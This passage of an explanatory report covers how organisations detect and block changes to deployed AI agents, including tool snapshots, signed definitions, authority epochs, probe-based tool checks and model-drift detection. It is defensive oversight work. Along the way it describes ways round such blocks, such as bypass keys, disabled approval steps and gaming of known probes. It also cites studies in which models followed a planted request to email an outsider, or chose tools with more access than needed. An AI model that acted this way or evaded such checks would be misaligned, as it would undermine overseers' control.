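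Sending a notice for every edit would produce a lot of notices. Most of the coding-agent releases that Paixão and colleagues examined changed neither the instructions nor the tools, so most release notices would have been irrelevant to an approver.

The usual reply is that notices should go out when an agent's authority changes, not after every edit. AWS similarly suggests sorting changes by their technical scope and business effect, so that the right people see the right changes "rather than everyone reviewing everything". Claude Code users reject the agent's plans far more often than its routine permission requests, which gives the reply some support, although they may reject more plans simply because the plans are wrong more often.

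An agent's approver needs to know about changes that undermine the evidence behind her approval, as well as changes to the agent's authority. Neither the GPT-4o update nor the three changes to Claude Code granted any new authority, so a rule based only on authority would have produced no notice of any of them. Yet an assistant that pays refunds to people who complain would have a serious fault if its model became sycophantic.

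Suppliers cannot always tell which changes matter, as OpenAI found with an update it considered subtle. The organisation can rely less on their judgment by running its own tests whenever the model, instructions or harness changes, and on a fixed schedule in case a supplier makes an unannounced change. It would then notify the approver if the results got worse. Changes that affect neither the agent's authority nor its test results can go in the log.

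Under this rule, the refund assistant would have produced at most nine notices in its year of changes: one each for the button, the credential, the automatic refunds and the new model, and five for the rises in the limit. That is a manageable number, but an approver responsible for 200 such agents would receive up to 1,800 a year, or about seven every working day, and would probably start to skim. The organisation could approve some changes in advance, such as small rises in a limit, or divide the notices among more approvers. It should also count how often a notice leads to a question or a refusal. If a hundred in a row lead to neither, it could send a notice about an invented change that no careful approver would accept, and see whether the approver objects.

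## Holding an upgrade until it is approved

Even after a well-written notice, the engineer can turn on automatic refunds before the risk reviewer answers. To prevent that, the retailer needs a technical block, which stops a change from taking effect until an approver agrees. A re-approval trigger is a rule that specifies which changes require a new approval. Software can enforce it by storing a record of the approved state, comparing the agent with that record before the agent acts, and blocking the action if they differ. Only an approver should be able to replace the stored record.

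### ChatGPT's stored copy of approved tools

When an administrator on one of ChatGPT's plans for organisations approves a connection to an MCP server, ChatGPT saves a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and their inputs, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. If the server's developer later changes a tool, ChatGPT keeps using the snapshot until an administrator reviews the change and publishes an update.

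The administrator starts the review by pressing "Refresh", which fetches the current list. On Enterprise and Edu plans, new actions (OpenAI's word for what a tool can do) start switched off, and ChatGPT shows changes to existing actions as a diff, a marked comparison of the old and new versions. The diff is much more useful to an approver than MCP's own message, which only indicates that the list has changed.

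Administrators can also decide in advance what happens to actions that an app adds later. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists three settings:

| Setting | What takes effect without another review |
|---|---|
| Enable all new actions | Everything the app adds |
| Only enable new read actions | New actions that read data |
| Disable new actions | Nothing new, but actions that are already on stay on |

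The middle setting can still expose data, because it allows actions that read it. If a supplier added an action that looked up customers' payment histories, this setting would allow it. Some apps have no settings for individual actions, so the administrator can only allow or block the whole app.

Separate settings control when ChatGPT asks for the user's approval before acting. It can ask every time, only before making changes, or only before actions that it does not classify as low-risk. For some apps, an administrator can let it perform every available action without asking. If an organisation combined this with "Enable all new actions", nothing in ChatGPT's own settings would block a new action in those apps, apart from OpenAI's general safety protections.

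The main weakness, which OpenAI confirms, is that "admins are not proactively notified when an app needs review". If a changed tool no longer matches the snapshot, calls to it can fail, but the error message doesn't suggest an update. The administrator may therefore first hear of the change from employees whose work has stopped, and feel pressure to publish the update quickly. Changes that remain compatible with the old version, such as a new optional input, may cause no error. An organisation can reduce the problem by having someone press "Refresh" every week.

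The snapshot also covers only a tool's description and inputs. The tool's code runs on the supplier's server, where the supplier can change it without changing the description or inputs.

### Separate consent from Microsoft and Google

Some actions in ChatGPT's Outlook, Teams and SharePoint apps also need organisation-wide permission from an administrator of Microsoft Entra, which controls access to an organisation's Microsoft accounts. According to OpenAI, granting a Microsoft permission doesn't turn on any action in ChatGPT, and blocking future actions in ChatGPT leaves existing Microsoft permissions in place. An engineer who wanted an assistant to start sending email might therefore need approval from both the Entra administrator and the ChatGPT administrator, who may be different people.

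Microsoft's consent screen gives less precise control than ChatGPT's settings. The ChatGPT administrator can remove optional permissions beforehand, but the Entra administrator must accept or cancel the whole request, even if it covers several apps. The request can also include permissions for "Upcoming" actions that ChatGPT does not offer yet. If the Entra administrator accepts them, only ChatGPT's settings will hold those actions back when ChatGPT adds them.

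OpenAI has moved its actions for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into its Google Drive app, and a customer's Google administrator may have to authorise the updated permissions before anyone can use the actions. OpenAI leaves them off for Enterprise and Edu customers until a ChatGPT administrator enables them, but turns them on by default for Business customers.

Consent of this kind works best when an app needs a permission it doesn't have, and is much weaker when an agent makes greater use of one it already has. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that an ordinary permission to send email does not specify the task or the recipient. An assistant with that permission could go from sending one reply when an employee clicks to sending hundreds on its own, and neither Microsoft nor Google would necessarily have a reason to ask for consent again.

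### Signed tool definitions

ChatGPT's snapshot protects only that platform's customers. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding a similar block to MCP itself. Its Enhanced Tool Definition Interface is meant to counter providers who get a harmless tool approved and then make it malicious.

The provider writes a definition with the tool's name, description, inputs, outputs, version and permissions, and signs it with a secret digital key. The MCP client uses a matching public key to check who signed the definition and whether anyone has altered it since. It also keeps the version number and a hash of each definition that the user approves. When it meets the tool again, it follows these rules:

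- If the signature is invalid, it rejects the tool.
- If the version and hash both match, it uses the tool.
- If the version matches but the hash doesn't, it records possible tampering and asks for a new approval.
- If the version is newer, it asks for a new approval.
- If the version is older, the organisation's policy determines whether to allow it, warn the user or block it.

The third rule is valuable because a provider can change a tool without changing its version number. In one of the paper's examples, a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper later starts copying financial documents. But a signature proves only who wrote the definition, and if the provider changes only the code on its server, the old definition still matches.

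Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts and the responses it returns. The hash would reveal some hidden changes, but new code could copy documents without altering the contract. A better defence in this case is to enforce the tool's permissions, since the user never let it read documents. If the tool already had that permission, the organisation would have to test what the tool does.

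The paper links to a working prototype but reports no measurements, so it can't show how often users would have to re-approve a tool or how carefully they would do so. The scheme also needs tool providers and makers of AI applications to adopt it. It sends approval requests to the user, who in a company is often an employee trying to finish a task. A company should instead send them to whoever approved the agent.

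### Credentials that stop working when the agent changes

ETDI checks only tools, so a new model or rewritten instructions would not trigger a review. Runtime capability attestation, which *Authorization Architectures* describes as a direction for research, would cover more of the agent by tying its credentials to its model, system prompt, list of tools and memory. If any of these changed, the credentials would become invalid until somebody authorised the agent again. This would suit agents that can install their own tools, because an agent that did so would immediately lose its access.

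*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives a detailed design for tools. Each agent has a certificate containing a hash of its tools' names, versions, code and permissions. Whenever the agent requests access to something, software recalculates the hash and refuses access if it doesn't match the certificate. A person or organisation must then authorise the new set of tools. The hash leaves out memories and user preferences because they change during ordinary use.

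In tests with groups of 5 to 20 agents, Zhou's system detected all seven types of attack that Zhou tried and raised no false alarms. The basic certificate check took about 97 microseconds, too short a delay to justify skipping it. But if a tool's code is secret, the hash can cover only its public description. The check then misses code changes that leave the description the same, as ChatGPT's snapshot does.

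A model's name is also weak evidence of which model is running. Zhou therefore proposes repeating recorded requests and comparing the new answers with the old ones. If a model passes *n* such checks, the share of requests on which it differs from the approved model is at most

1 − α^(1/n)

where α is the accepted chance of error. With 100 checks and a 5% chance of error, the limit is about 3%. The method works best for models that reliably give the same answer to the same request, and Zhou found that this consistency varied 5.8-fold across nine models.

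*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt just before the model runs, and refuses the request if any of them differs from the approved version. The test was a simulation in code. The design does not check the computer, the container (the packaged environment in which the agent runs) or any other agent that the request later reaches. A retailer could therefore confirm that its own assistant was unchanged without learning that an outside company's fraud-detection agent, consulted by the assistant, had a new model.

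Blocking every change would make these designs tiresome to use. Zhang and Zhang set a fixed ceiling that no evidence from the agent can raise. They also define a "transition envelope", a list of the kinds of change that leave an approval in force. Any other change suspends the approval before the agent's next protected action, even if that action is small and within the ceiling. The retailer might keep its approval in force after corrections to wording, but not after a switch to a different supplier's model.

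Zhang and Zhang also list a move from one phase of a task to another, such as from drafting a message to sending it, as a relevant change. The model, harness and tools can all stay the same during such a move, so a hash of them would not change. Zhang and Zhang recommend an explicit gate between the phases. At the retailer, that gate would have stood between recommending a refund and paying it.

### Actions approved before the change

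A block on new requests can miss actions that are already waiting in a queue. Shajari deals with these using an authority epoch, a number that rises by one whenever the agent's effective authority changes, whether it grows or shrinks. The paper illustrates this with a trading order:

1. The agent proposes an order. Software authorises it and attaches the current epoch, 41.
2. The order waits in a queue.
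3. New evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, so the epoch becomes 42.
4. Another program takes the order from the queue. The software that guards access to the broker compares 41 with 42 and refuses the order.
5. If the organisation allows the order to be reconsidered, it has to pass every check again under epoch 42.

A system that cancelled authorisations only after a policy edit would have sent the order to the broker, because nobody edited a policy in this example.

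The epoch shows that the authorisation is old, but not whether the order exceeds the current limit. Suppose the order is for $8,000 and the limit falls from $10,000 to $9,000. The software refuses the order at step 4, but the order can pass at step 5. If the limit falls to $5,000, the order fails at both steps.

*Matoi* (2026) applies the idea to refunds. A support workflow prepares a $73 refund when the limit is $80. The limit then drops to $40, so the workflow is no longer allowed to pay the refund, even though the refund has not changed. The paper also warns against refusing an action because of an irrelevant difference, such as a new theme.

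An authorisation can also go out of date even when the agent's authority stays the same. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but before payment a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The agent's limit is still $5,000, so its authority epoch would not change. Shajari provides an optional second version number for the conditions behind a particular action, which could reveal the change.

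These checks have to run where the action happens. If software compares the numbers and then waits a minute before paying, the authority could change in that minute. Shajari accepts that the guarantee depends on how the payment or trading system completes an action.

### What each block would have stopped at the retailer

The blocks cover different changes. This table considers each of the retailer's tickets alone, as if an approver had accepted the earlier ones.

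| Ticket | Snapshot of approved tools | Credentials tied to model, instructions and tools | Approved authority enforced by the payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Apply" button | No | No | No |
| 2. Own payment credential | Yes, because of the new refund tool | Yes | Yes, because the approval allows no payments |
| 3. Automatic refunds | No | No | Yes, because no employee has clicked |
| 4. Higher refund limit | No | No | Yes |
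| 5. New model | No | Yes | No |

Checks on the agent's parts would have missed the changes that removed employees from the decision. To stop those changes, the payment system would need its own copy of the approved limit and a way to confirm that an employee had clicked. The engineers who maintain the assistant should not be able to edit that copy.

*Authorization Architectures* describes a trade-off in where to put such checks. Software close to the model has access to the task and the conversation, but it is easier to bypass than software close to the payment, which may receive only a valid credential and an amount. The retailer could use both, with the payment system enforcing the limit and the harness checking that the refund relates to the customer's request.

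### An experiment with robot upgrades

A block can keep an upgrade waiting, but the approver still needs evidence about whether to release it. Qin and colleagues tested a way of gathering that evidence on a simulated robot arm, which had to grasp, align and place objects despite sensor noise, delays and random changes in position. Their system applied four checks to each new version of a skill:

- **Interface:** can the rest of the system still use it?
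- **Policy:** do the existing rules cover everything it can do?
- **Behaviour:** does it retry, break rules or act abnormally more often?
- **Recovery:** can the system still stop it and restore the old version?

The behaviour check matters because a version can stay within every limit and still be worse. In the paper's example, a new grasping skill succeeds more often but uses 40% more force and skips a check of the arm's alignment. The force remains below the safety limit, so checking each action separately reveals no problem. But the rate of abnormal events rises from 5% to 18%.

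A new version passed through seven stages:

1. The system registered it without letting it run.
2. The system applied the compatibility checks.
3. The version ran in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.
4. It ran in shadow, receiving the same live inputs as the current version but without controlling the arm.
5. The system activated it if the results were good enough.
6. The system monitored it in use.
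7. If it deteriorated, the system restored the old version and kept a record.

The researchers prepared 14 candidate versions of each of three skills, and deliberately put faults in eight of each 14. They then compared three policies over six rounds of upgrades, repeating the experiment with 15 random seeds, which vary the starting conditions. These were the average results in the last round:

| | No upgrades | Upgrades without checks | Upgrades with checks |
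|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Activated upgrades that led to unsafe behaviour | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Task runs that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The differences in safety between checked and unchecked upgrades are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003 for unsafe activations and p = 0.016 for rule violations). The difference in completed tasks could be due to chance (p = 0.094), and Qin and colleagues estimate that they would need 25 to 30 seeds to find out.

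On these averages, unchecked upgrades raised the completion rate by 7.4 percentage points over no upgrades, while checked upgrades raised it by only 1.9, about a quarter as much. This is at odds with Qin and colleagues' conclusion that checking keeps most of the benefit of upgrading. Never upgrading was just as safe as checked upgrades and nearly as successful. The 60% figure also depends heavily on the researchers' choices, because 57% of the candidates were faulty and the unchecked system installed whatever it received.

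The initial checks accepted all 18 good candidates and blocked 18 of the 24 faulty ones. The six they missed had faults too small to cross the thresholds, and the later stages were meant to catch these. Loosening the thresholds by 10% cut the share of faulty candidates blocked to 37.5%, and tightening them by 10% raised it to 100%.

A separate test suggests that a cautious approval process can also block good upgrades. The process was tested under three sets of rules, for simulation, for real robots and for robots working near people, and it stopped every faulty upgrade under all three. The paper also reports a "false-accept rate" of 54% to 64%, which is impossible if no faulty upgrades were accepted. Based on the paper's explanation, the figure appears to count good upgrades that were rejected. If so, the process rejected more than half of them.

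Shadow running was worthwhile because it found 40% of the problems detected before activation. The sandbox found the other 60%. Some versions retried too often only under live timing, which the sandbox did not reproduce. Qin and colleagues calculated that 6.2% of activated upgrades would have been unsafe without the shadow stage, and 16.7% with only the interface and policy checks. They derived both figures from recorded data, but they also reran the process without the shadow stage on five seeds and got similar results.

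Restoring the old version was less reliable. When the researchers added noise, delays or unfamiliar conditions after activation, the system recovered in about 80% of attempts. An approver should therefore not accept a doubtful upgrade just because someone can reverse it later.

### What the experiment can't show about office work

Shadow running should transfer well to an office. The retailer could run a new model alongside the old one for a month, with both recommending refunds and staff acting only on the old model's recommendations. But customers would not interact with the new model, so the retailer would not learn whether they could talk it into a refund.

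Recovery is harder to transfer to the retailer, which can't instantly reverse a payment or take back an email a customer has read. The simulator could put the arm back instantly, which Qin and colleagues admit makes the problem too easy.

The researchers also knew which upgrades were faulty because they had created the faults. People in an office may disagree about what counts as a fault, since a change such as the retailer's automatic refunds can work as intended and still be unacceptable. The policy check comes closest to catching such a change, because it looks for powers that the existing rules don't cover.

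The experiment had no human approvers either. Software checked each candidate in about 7 milliseconds in the simplest simulation and in a few seconds with realistic physics. A person might take a week, and in that time the engineers might look for a way to bypass the review.

### Emergency fixes and ways around the block

Blocks are most likely to cause trouble when something breaks while the approver is asleep. Many emergencies can be handled without her approval, because under Zhang and Zhang's model anyone running the system can reduce the agent's authority at any time. An engineer could switch off automatic refunds or withdraw the payment credential, then ask for approval before restoring either.

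A block can also delay a repair. Suppose a supplier fixes a security flaw in the refund tool's code. Under Zhou's design, the fix would change the code's hash, and the assistant would lose its access until somebody approved the new version. ChatGPT's snapshot doesn't cover the code, so it would let through both the fix and a malicious change.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design for cloud systems in which agents have no permanent credentials for making changes, and a broker checks each request before carrying it out. If the broker can't find out whether someone has revoked an authorisation, it blocks the request. Emergency ("break-glass") access for people follows a separate procedure, so an agent can't get past the block by declaring an emergency.

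The retailer would need rules for its own emergency access. It could name the people allowed to use it, alert the approver immediately, and automatically reverse the change after 24 hours unless she accepts it. The time limit matters because emergency fixes tend to stay in place. An engineer could easily have presented the assistant's payment credential as an urgent repair in the week before Christmas, and afterwards nobody would have had a reason to remove it.

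The simplest way around a block is to use a credential that works without going through it. If the assistant holds a general key to the payment system, it can issue refunds directly, even when the broker would refuse them. Zhang and Zhang's proof that an agent can't exceed its ceiling assumes that every protected action goes through a monitor the agent can't alter. An organisation that adds a block should therefore find and cancel any old keys that bypass it.

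People can also legitimately control the settings that are meant to restrain them. OpenAI's workspace permissions for when ChatGPT must ask for approval apply to ordinary conversations, but the person who builds a Workspace Agent chooses which app actions it can use and when it asks for approval. If the retailer built its refund assistant this way, the engineer who wanted automatic refunds might also be able to switch off the approval step.

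A slow procedure makes such detours more tempting. *Authorization Architectures* warns that heavy controls can drive employees to build agents in secret and recommends making the approved route easier than the unapproved one. For the retailer, that might mean approving a routine model change within a day if it passes the agreed tests.

### Approvers who accept everything

A technical block can prove that somebody approved a change, but not that they thought about it. *Authorization Architectures* warns that people who get too many requests may choose an option such as "remember my approval" to stop the requests. One careless decision would then permit later changes as well. But if there are too few requests, the approver may be consulted only just before an irreversible step.

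The paper recommends showing a person the proposed action, its target, the data involved and the authority behind it, and offering choices beyond yes and no, such as approving the action once or narrowing its scope. An upgrade request could work the same way. The approver might accept a new model but keep the €50 limit, or allow automatic refunds for two weeks and then review the results. Microsoft's consent screen makes such conditional approval harder because an administrator must accept or cancel the whole request.

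The approver also needs to be able to refuse without stopping everyone's work. If the old version of an agent keeps running while she decides, a delay only postpones the benefit of the upgrade. If a supplier has already replaced the old tool, staff may be unable to issue refunds during the review, and she will probably approve the new tool to get them working again. A customer could avoid this with a contract that requires the supplier to keep the old version available for 30 days after a change.

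## Finding changes that nobody declared

An undeclared change reaches a running agent without anyone reporting it to the people responsible for the agent. A technical block can hold only the changes that pass through it, and a change made with an old access key or in a supplier's code may bypass it. To find undeclared changes, an organisation has to compare the agent's current access and behaviour with what somebody approved. The easiest place to start is its own records.

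### Comparing the manifest with the credentials now in force

The refund assistant's approved manifest lists one credential, which gives read access to orders. A short script could query the retailer's systems every night to find which accounts the assistant uses and what each account can do, then report anything missing from the manifest. It would have reported the write access to payments the morning after the engineer granted it in June, about five months before automatic refunds began.

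The script would have missed the other four changes. The "apply" button used the employee's login, the automatic refunds and higher limits used a credential the assistant already had, and the new model needed no extra access to the retailer's systems.

The script has to get its data from the systems that enforce access. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) wrote manifests for 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to those manifests, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their software found all 33 changes and classified each correctly. But it compared manifests only with each other, so it would have missed any change an engineer made to an agent without updating its manifest.

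Even a correct list of permissions can understate an agent's access. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the authority somebody has granted from the authority the agent can still reach. For example, an engineer might delete the assistant's payment permission at noon, but a token issued that morning keeps working until evening. A full check therefore also covers active tokens, saved sessions and any access another account has passed on.

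Leftover access is risky because agents may use it. In a small simulation, Yu and colleagues had a language model read, draft, send and archive an email. The model then received a planted request to send a second email to an outsider. It did so in all nine runs in which it kept its permission to send, and in none of the three in which the permission expired after use. The simulation covered only one workflow and one small model, but *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a larger study in which six of 11 models chose a tool with more access than they needed in over 30% of cases.

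### Listing the agent's write actions

An agent approved only to read should have an empty list of write actions, so one entry is enough to raise an alarm. At the retailer, the first refund paid through the assistant's own credential would have been that entry.

The list should come from the log of the system that receives the action, not from tool labels, which can be missing or wrong. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined the labels on 98,291 tools that suppliers offer through MCP, and found that 26% had none of the standard ones, such as whether a tool only reads or can destroy data. The other tools' labels are the supplier's own description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises makers of AI applications not to trust such descriptions by default, partly because they can leave out side effects.

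A payment log also misses some changes. It would not have revealed the "apply" button, since those refunds appeared under the employee's name. It would not have distinguished automatic refunds from clicked ones either, because by then both went through the assistant's credential. At most, a refund at three in the morning might have made somebody suspicious.

### Counting the refunds that nobody decided

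To find the automatic refunds, the retailer has to check each payment for a matching record of an employee's click. Suppose it pays 1,000 refunds a week, of which 550 are for less than €50. The share paid without a human decision would jump from zero to 55% in the week the setting changed. The share would rise again with each increase in the limit, and the largest refund paid without a click would show roughly where the new limit was.

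The count includes every click as a decision, even a careless one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and testing reviewers with planted errors. If the typical time before a click had fallen from 40 seconds to three when the "apply" button appeared, the retailer would have had a reason to test its reviewers with planted errors.

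*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates two rates:

- approval rate = approved proposals ÷ reviewed proposals
- unmodified approval rate = proposals approved without a human change ÷ reviewed proposals

A reviewer who approves every refund but corrects half the amounts has an approval rate of 100% and an unmodified rate of 50%. Removing that reviewer would be a serious mistake, even though the approval rate makes the removal look harmless.

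Averages can also hide a change. Suppose staff used to accept 90% of both small and large refund recommendations, and now accept all the small ones and 80% of the large ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the overall rate is still 90%. The retailer should calculate the rates separately for different sizes of refund, and keep records of rejected recommendations as well as paid ones.

Each of the three checks finds different changes:

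| Change | Credentials against the manifest | List of write actions | Share without a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Apply" button | Missed | Missed | Missed, though quicker clicks may hint at it |
| Own payment credential | Found | Found at the first refund | Missed |
| Automatic refunds | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Higher limits | Missed | Missed | Found |
| New model | Missed | Missed | Missed |

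A check for a new model is easy to add. The harness's log should show the name of the model it calls, and the nightly script could compare that name with the one in the manifest. This works only if the supplier changes the model's name whenever it changes the model.

### Tracking a model's log probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with each answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers to look for unannounced changes. Its test is to send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities. The prompt is unrelated to the customer's work, but retraining usually alters weights throughout the model, so the log probabilities shift even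 for "x".

They also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because suppliers process requests in batches and on different machines. The method therefore tests whether a difference is larger than this ordinary variation would produce:

1. Collect, say, ten replies from before the suspected change and ten from after it.
2. Average each token's log probability within each group, and measure the gap between the two sets of averages.
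3. Shuffle the 20 replies into two random groups of ten and measure the gap again. Repeat this many times.
4. If very few shuffles give a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It scored an AUC of 0.915, meaning that a comparison with an altered model produced a larger gap than a comparison between identical models about 91.5% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Checking one model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Two older methods cost $146 and $332 and were less accurate.

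Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which suppliers offer models, every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the gap was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models whose weights are public, and none at the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. They asked four of the suppliers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two would not give details, so it is uncertain how many of the 37 were real.

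The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many suppliers, returned them.

### Prompts on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the text of the model's replies. It looks for "border inputs", prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, the least random setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time. On a border input it alternates between two, and even a slight change to the model can break the tie.

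To find border inputs, the software sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose replies vary. It then sends five of them 50 times each to collect reference replies. For each later check, it sends the five prompts three times each and measures how much the replies differ from the reference.

Three replies per prompt is a very small sample. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row with probability 2 × (½)³, or 25%. If the replies are independent, the chance of this happening on all five prompts is (¼)⁵, or about 0.1%. Averaging over several prompts therefore removes much of the randomness. When monitoring real suppliers, Chauvin and colleagues also required a shift to last at least four days.

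In tests on nine small open models, B3IT scored an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of about $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best rival method that also used only text scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 to reach 0.88. Over 23 days, B3IT found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. The supplier Together AI confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

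In a later search, B3IT found border inputs at 78% of the 131 endpoints, a far larger share than return log probabilities. But the study used cheap endpoints, and the method could not work at two of them because the supplier hid the start of the model's reasoning. The results may not carry over to the most expensive models.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that uses the same ordinary-language prompts for every model, which avoids the search for border inputs. The method accumulates evidence over time, so a customer can keep monitoring until the evidence is strong enough.

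All these methods query the model directly, so they would miss a change in the harness, such as the instruction that limited the length of Claude Code's answers in April 2026. A text prompt might also have missed the bug fix that changed how two of OpenAI's models handled images. A saved set of photographs would be a better test for a retailer that judges photographs of damaged goods.

### Comparing a tool's answers with recorded ones

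Software that connects agents to tools often accepts a changed tool without flagging the change. In one test, *SchemaCaps* (2026) altered a file-reading tool during a session, removing a restriction on which files it could read and adding an option to send data to a web address. The tool's name and description stayed the same. The official MCP code for Python and TypeScript sent requests using the new options without asking for approval again. Comparing saved tool definitions would reveal this change, but would miss a change that affected only the tool's behaviour.

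*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) identifies a tool by how it replies to test requests. When an organisation admits a tool, the software sends it up to 512 valid requests and records the replies. Later, the software repeats some or all of the requests and measures how much the new replies differ from the old ones, ignoring details that vary anyway, such as timestamps. It can refuse the tool if the difference exceeds a threshold.

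To see how often real tools change, the researchers recorded answers from 59 tools on 16 published servers, pinned every server to an exact version and repeated the probes eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their answers by more than their usual variation:

- Three weather tools returned new weather data, as they should.
- Three others changed after a reinstall of the same pinned versions. A software library underneath them had no exact pin, and its error messages had changed.
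- A tool that recommends pages of Amazon's documentation drifted further each month, until by day 55 its answers no longer matched the recorded ones at all. The researchers suspect the service behind it but did not find the cause.

None of these changes looked malicious. An automatic check using at most 32 probes would have refused only three of the seven tools. Three of the tools it would have accepted had only one recorded probe, too little evidence for a refusal.

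A second experiment measured the harm from changed tools. An agent worked on 16 tasks using calculators, unit converters and similar tools, some of which the researchers had replaced with versions that gave wrong values under the same names. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of the tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. Wrong answers fell from 93 to 20, and ProbeID refused 102 requests. It raised no false alarms on genuine tools.

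The benchmark scored every task as a success, with or without the wrong values. A retailer that monitored only whether its assistant finished its tasks would therefore have missed the errors.

All the remaining wrong values came from two tools. One worked on named tables of numbers, and the probes referred to tables that did not exist, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error. The other took requests so complicated that the software could construct only seven different probes, none of which reached the altered part. More repetitions would not have helped with either tool, and somebody would have had to write better probes.

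Using every probe took about 126,000 requests to protect 16 tasks. Checking only whether each answer was identical, with 32 probes per tool, took about 8,400 requests but left eight tasks tainted. Chen and colleagues chose that setting after seeing earlier results, so it may do less well elsewhere.

### How often MCP servers change

Checks also have to happen often enough. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry, a public directory, for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of server records had changed in some way, and 3.3% had a new description.

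A few servers changed repeatedly. The most active 5% produced 61% of all changes, and three-quarters of servers never changed. About 1.47% of records changed on a typical day. If those changes had been spread randomly across servers, 36% of servers would have changed within a month, much more than actually did.

Bharti tested whether past changes could show which servers to recheck, by ranking servers on those changes and rechecking the top 5%. This caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed, and roughly 10% once new arrivals were included. A server that had changed its description before was almost five times as likely to do so again, but only 5% of servers had any such history, and the ranking could not distinguish between the rest. It also could not include servers that had not yet arrived, which made up about half of those that changed.

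Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and sweeping the whole registry periodically. Rechecking changed descriptions would mean about 39 checks a day, and a monthly sweep about 630 more. This advice is for someone who screens the entire registry. A retailer that uses five servers can check all five every night.

The study did not observe live tools. A registry description is at most 100 characters long, and a supplier can change what its tools do without editing it. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) notes that the registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so nobody can use it to detect changes. Tool definitions seem to change considerably. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and latest versions of 515 servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The time between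 versions differed from server to server, so the figures give no monthly rate, but they are a good reason not to assume that a tool is unchanged because its registry entry is.

### How many probes are enough

Suppose an outside fraud-checking tool changes its answer for 1% of possible claims. A random probe has a 99% chance of missing the change, so the chance that *m* independent probes all miss it is

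0.99^m

If a change affects one claim in a hundred, 100 probes will miss it about 37% of the time, and 300 will miss it about 5% of the time. Getting the chance of a miss below 1% takes 459 probes. If the change affects only one claim in a thousand, 300 probes will miss it 74% of the time.

The retailer could spread the probes over several days by recording several thousand answers before the approval and drawing a fresh 100 at random each day. It would have a 37% chance of missing the 1% change on the first day, about 5% after three days and less than 0.1% after a week. Repeating the same 100 probes would not improve the odds, because probes that missed the change on the first day would miss it every day. Drawing the probes at random and in secret also makes it harder for a dishonest supplier to answer known probes correctly while changing everything else.

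Chen and colleagues checked this reasoning on a live tool that added numbers. When an altered copy differed on 15% of inputs, eight random probes distinguished it from the original in 73% of trials, as the formula predicts. Probes that included extreme values, such as the largest allowed number, detected the change every time, partly because the copy happened to differ on many of those values. A retailer could similarly add test claims just above and below its refund limit, where a mistake would be costly.

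The formula assumes that one different answer is enough to raise an alarm, but a check that tolerates some variation needs more evidence. Chen and colleagues also tested altered versions of 22 tools, each differing from the original on one input in twenty. With its original threshold, ProbeID missed 14 of the 22, even after using every probe.

### What probes can't reveal

Probes reveal only changes that affect the tool's answers. If the fraud-checking company starts keeping customers' complaints and selling them to advertisers, the tool still returns the same fraud score, so every probe matches and the retailer doesn't learn of the change. If the tool runs on the retailer's own computers, its network traffic may show data going somewhere new. If it runs on the supplier's computers, the retailer has to rely on its contract and on audits.

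Tools that change things are also hard to probe. A test refund, for example, would pay a real customer. Chen and colleagues recommend testing an isolated copy that is reset to the same state before each round. In one experiment, a tool added to a running total with each call, so repeated probes got different answers even though the tool hadn't changed. ProbeID rejected the genuine version every time until the researchers gave it a fresh copy for each round. However, tests on a copy can miss changes the supplier has made to the live service.

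The recorded answers can also be wrong from the start. If a tool was already giving bad answers when it was approved, ProbeID will accept it for as long as it keeps giving them.

### Deciding whether a detected change matters

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not that the change is material. Chauvin and colleagues' methods cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and neither necessarily makes refunds worse. The cause may even be on the customer's side. During the eleven-week study, one tool's answer changed because somebody had renamed a folder on the researchers' computer.

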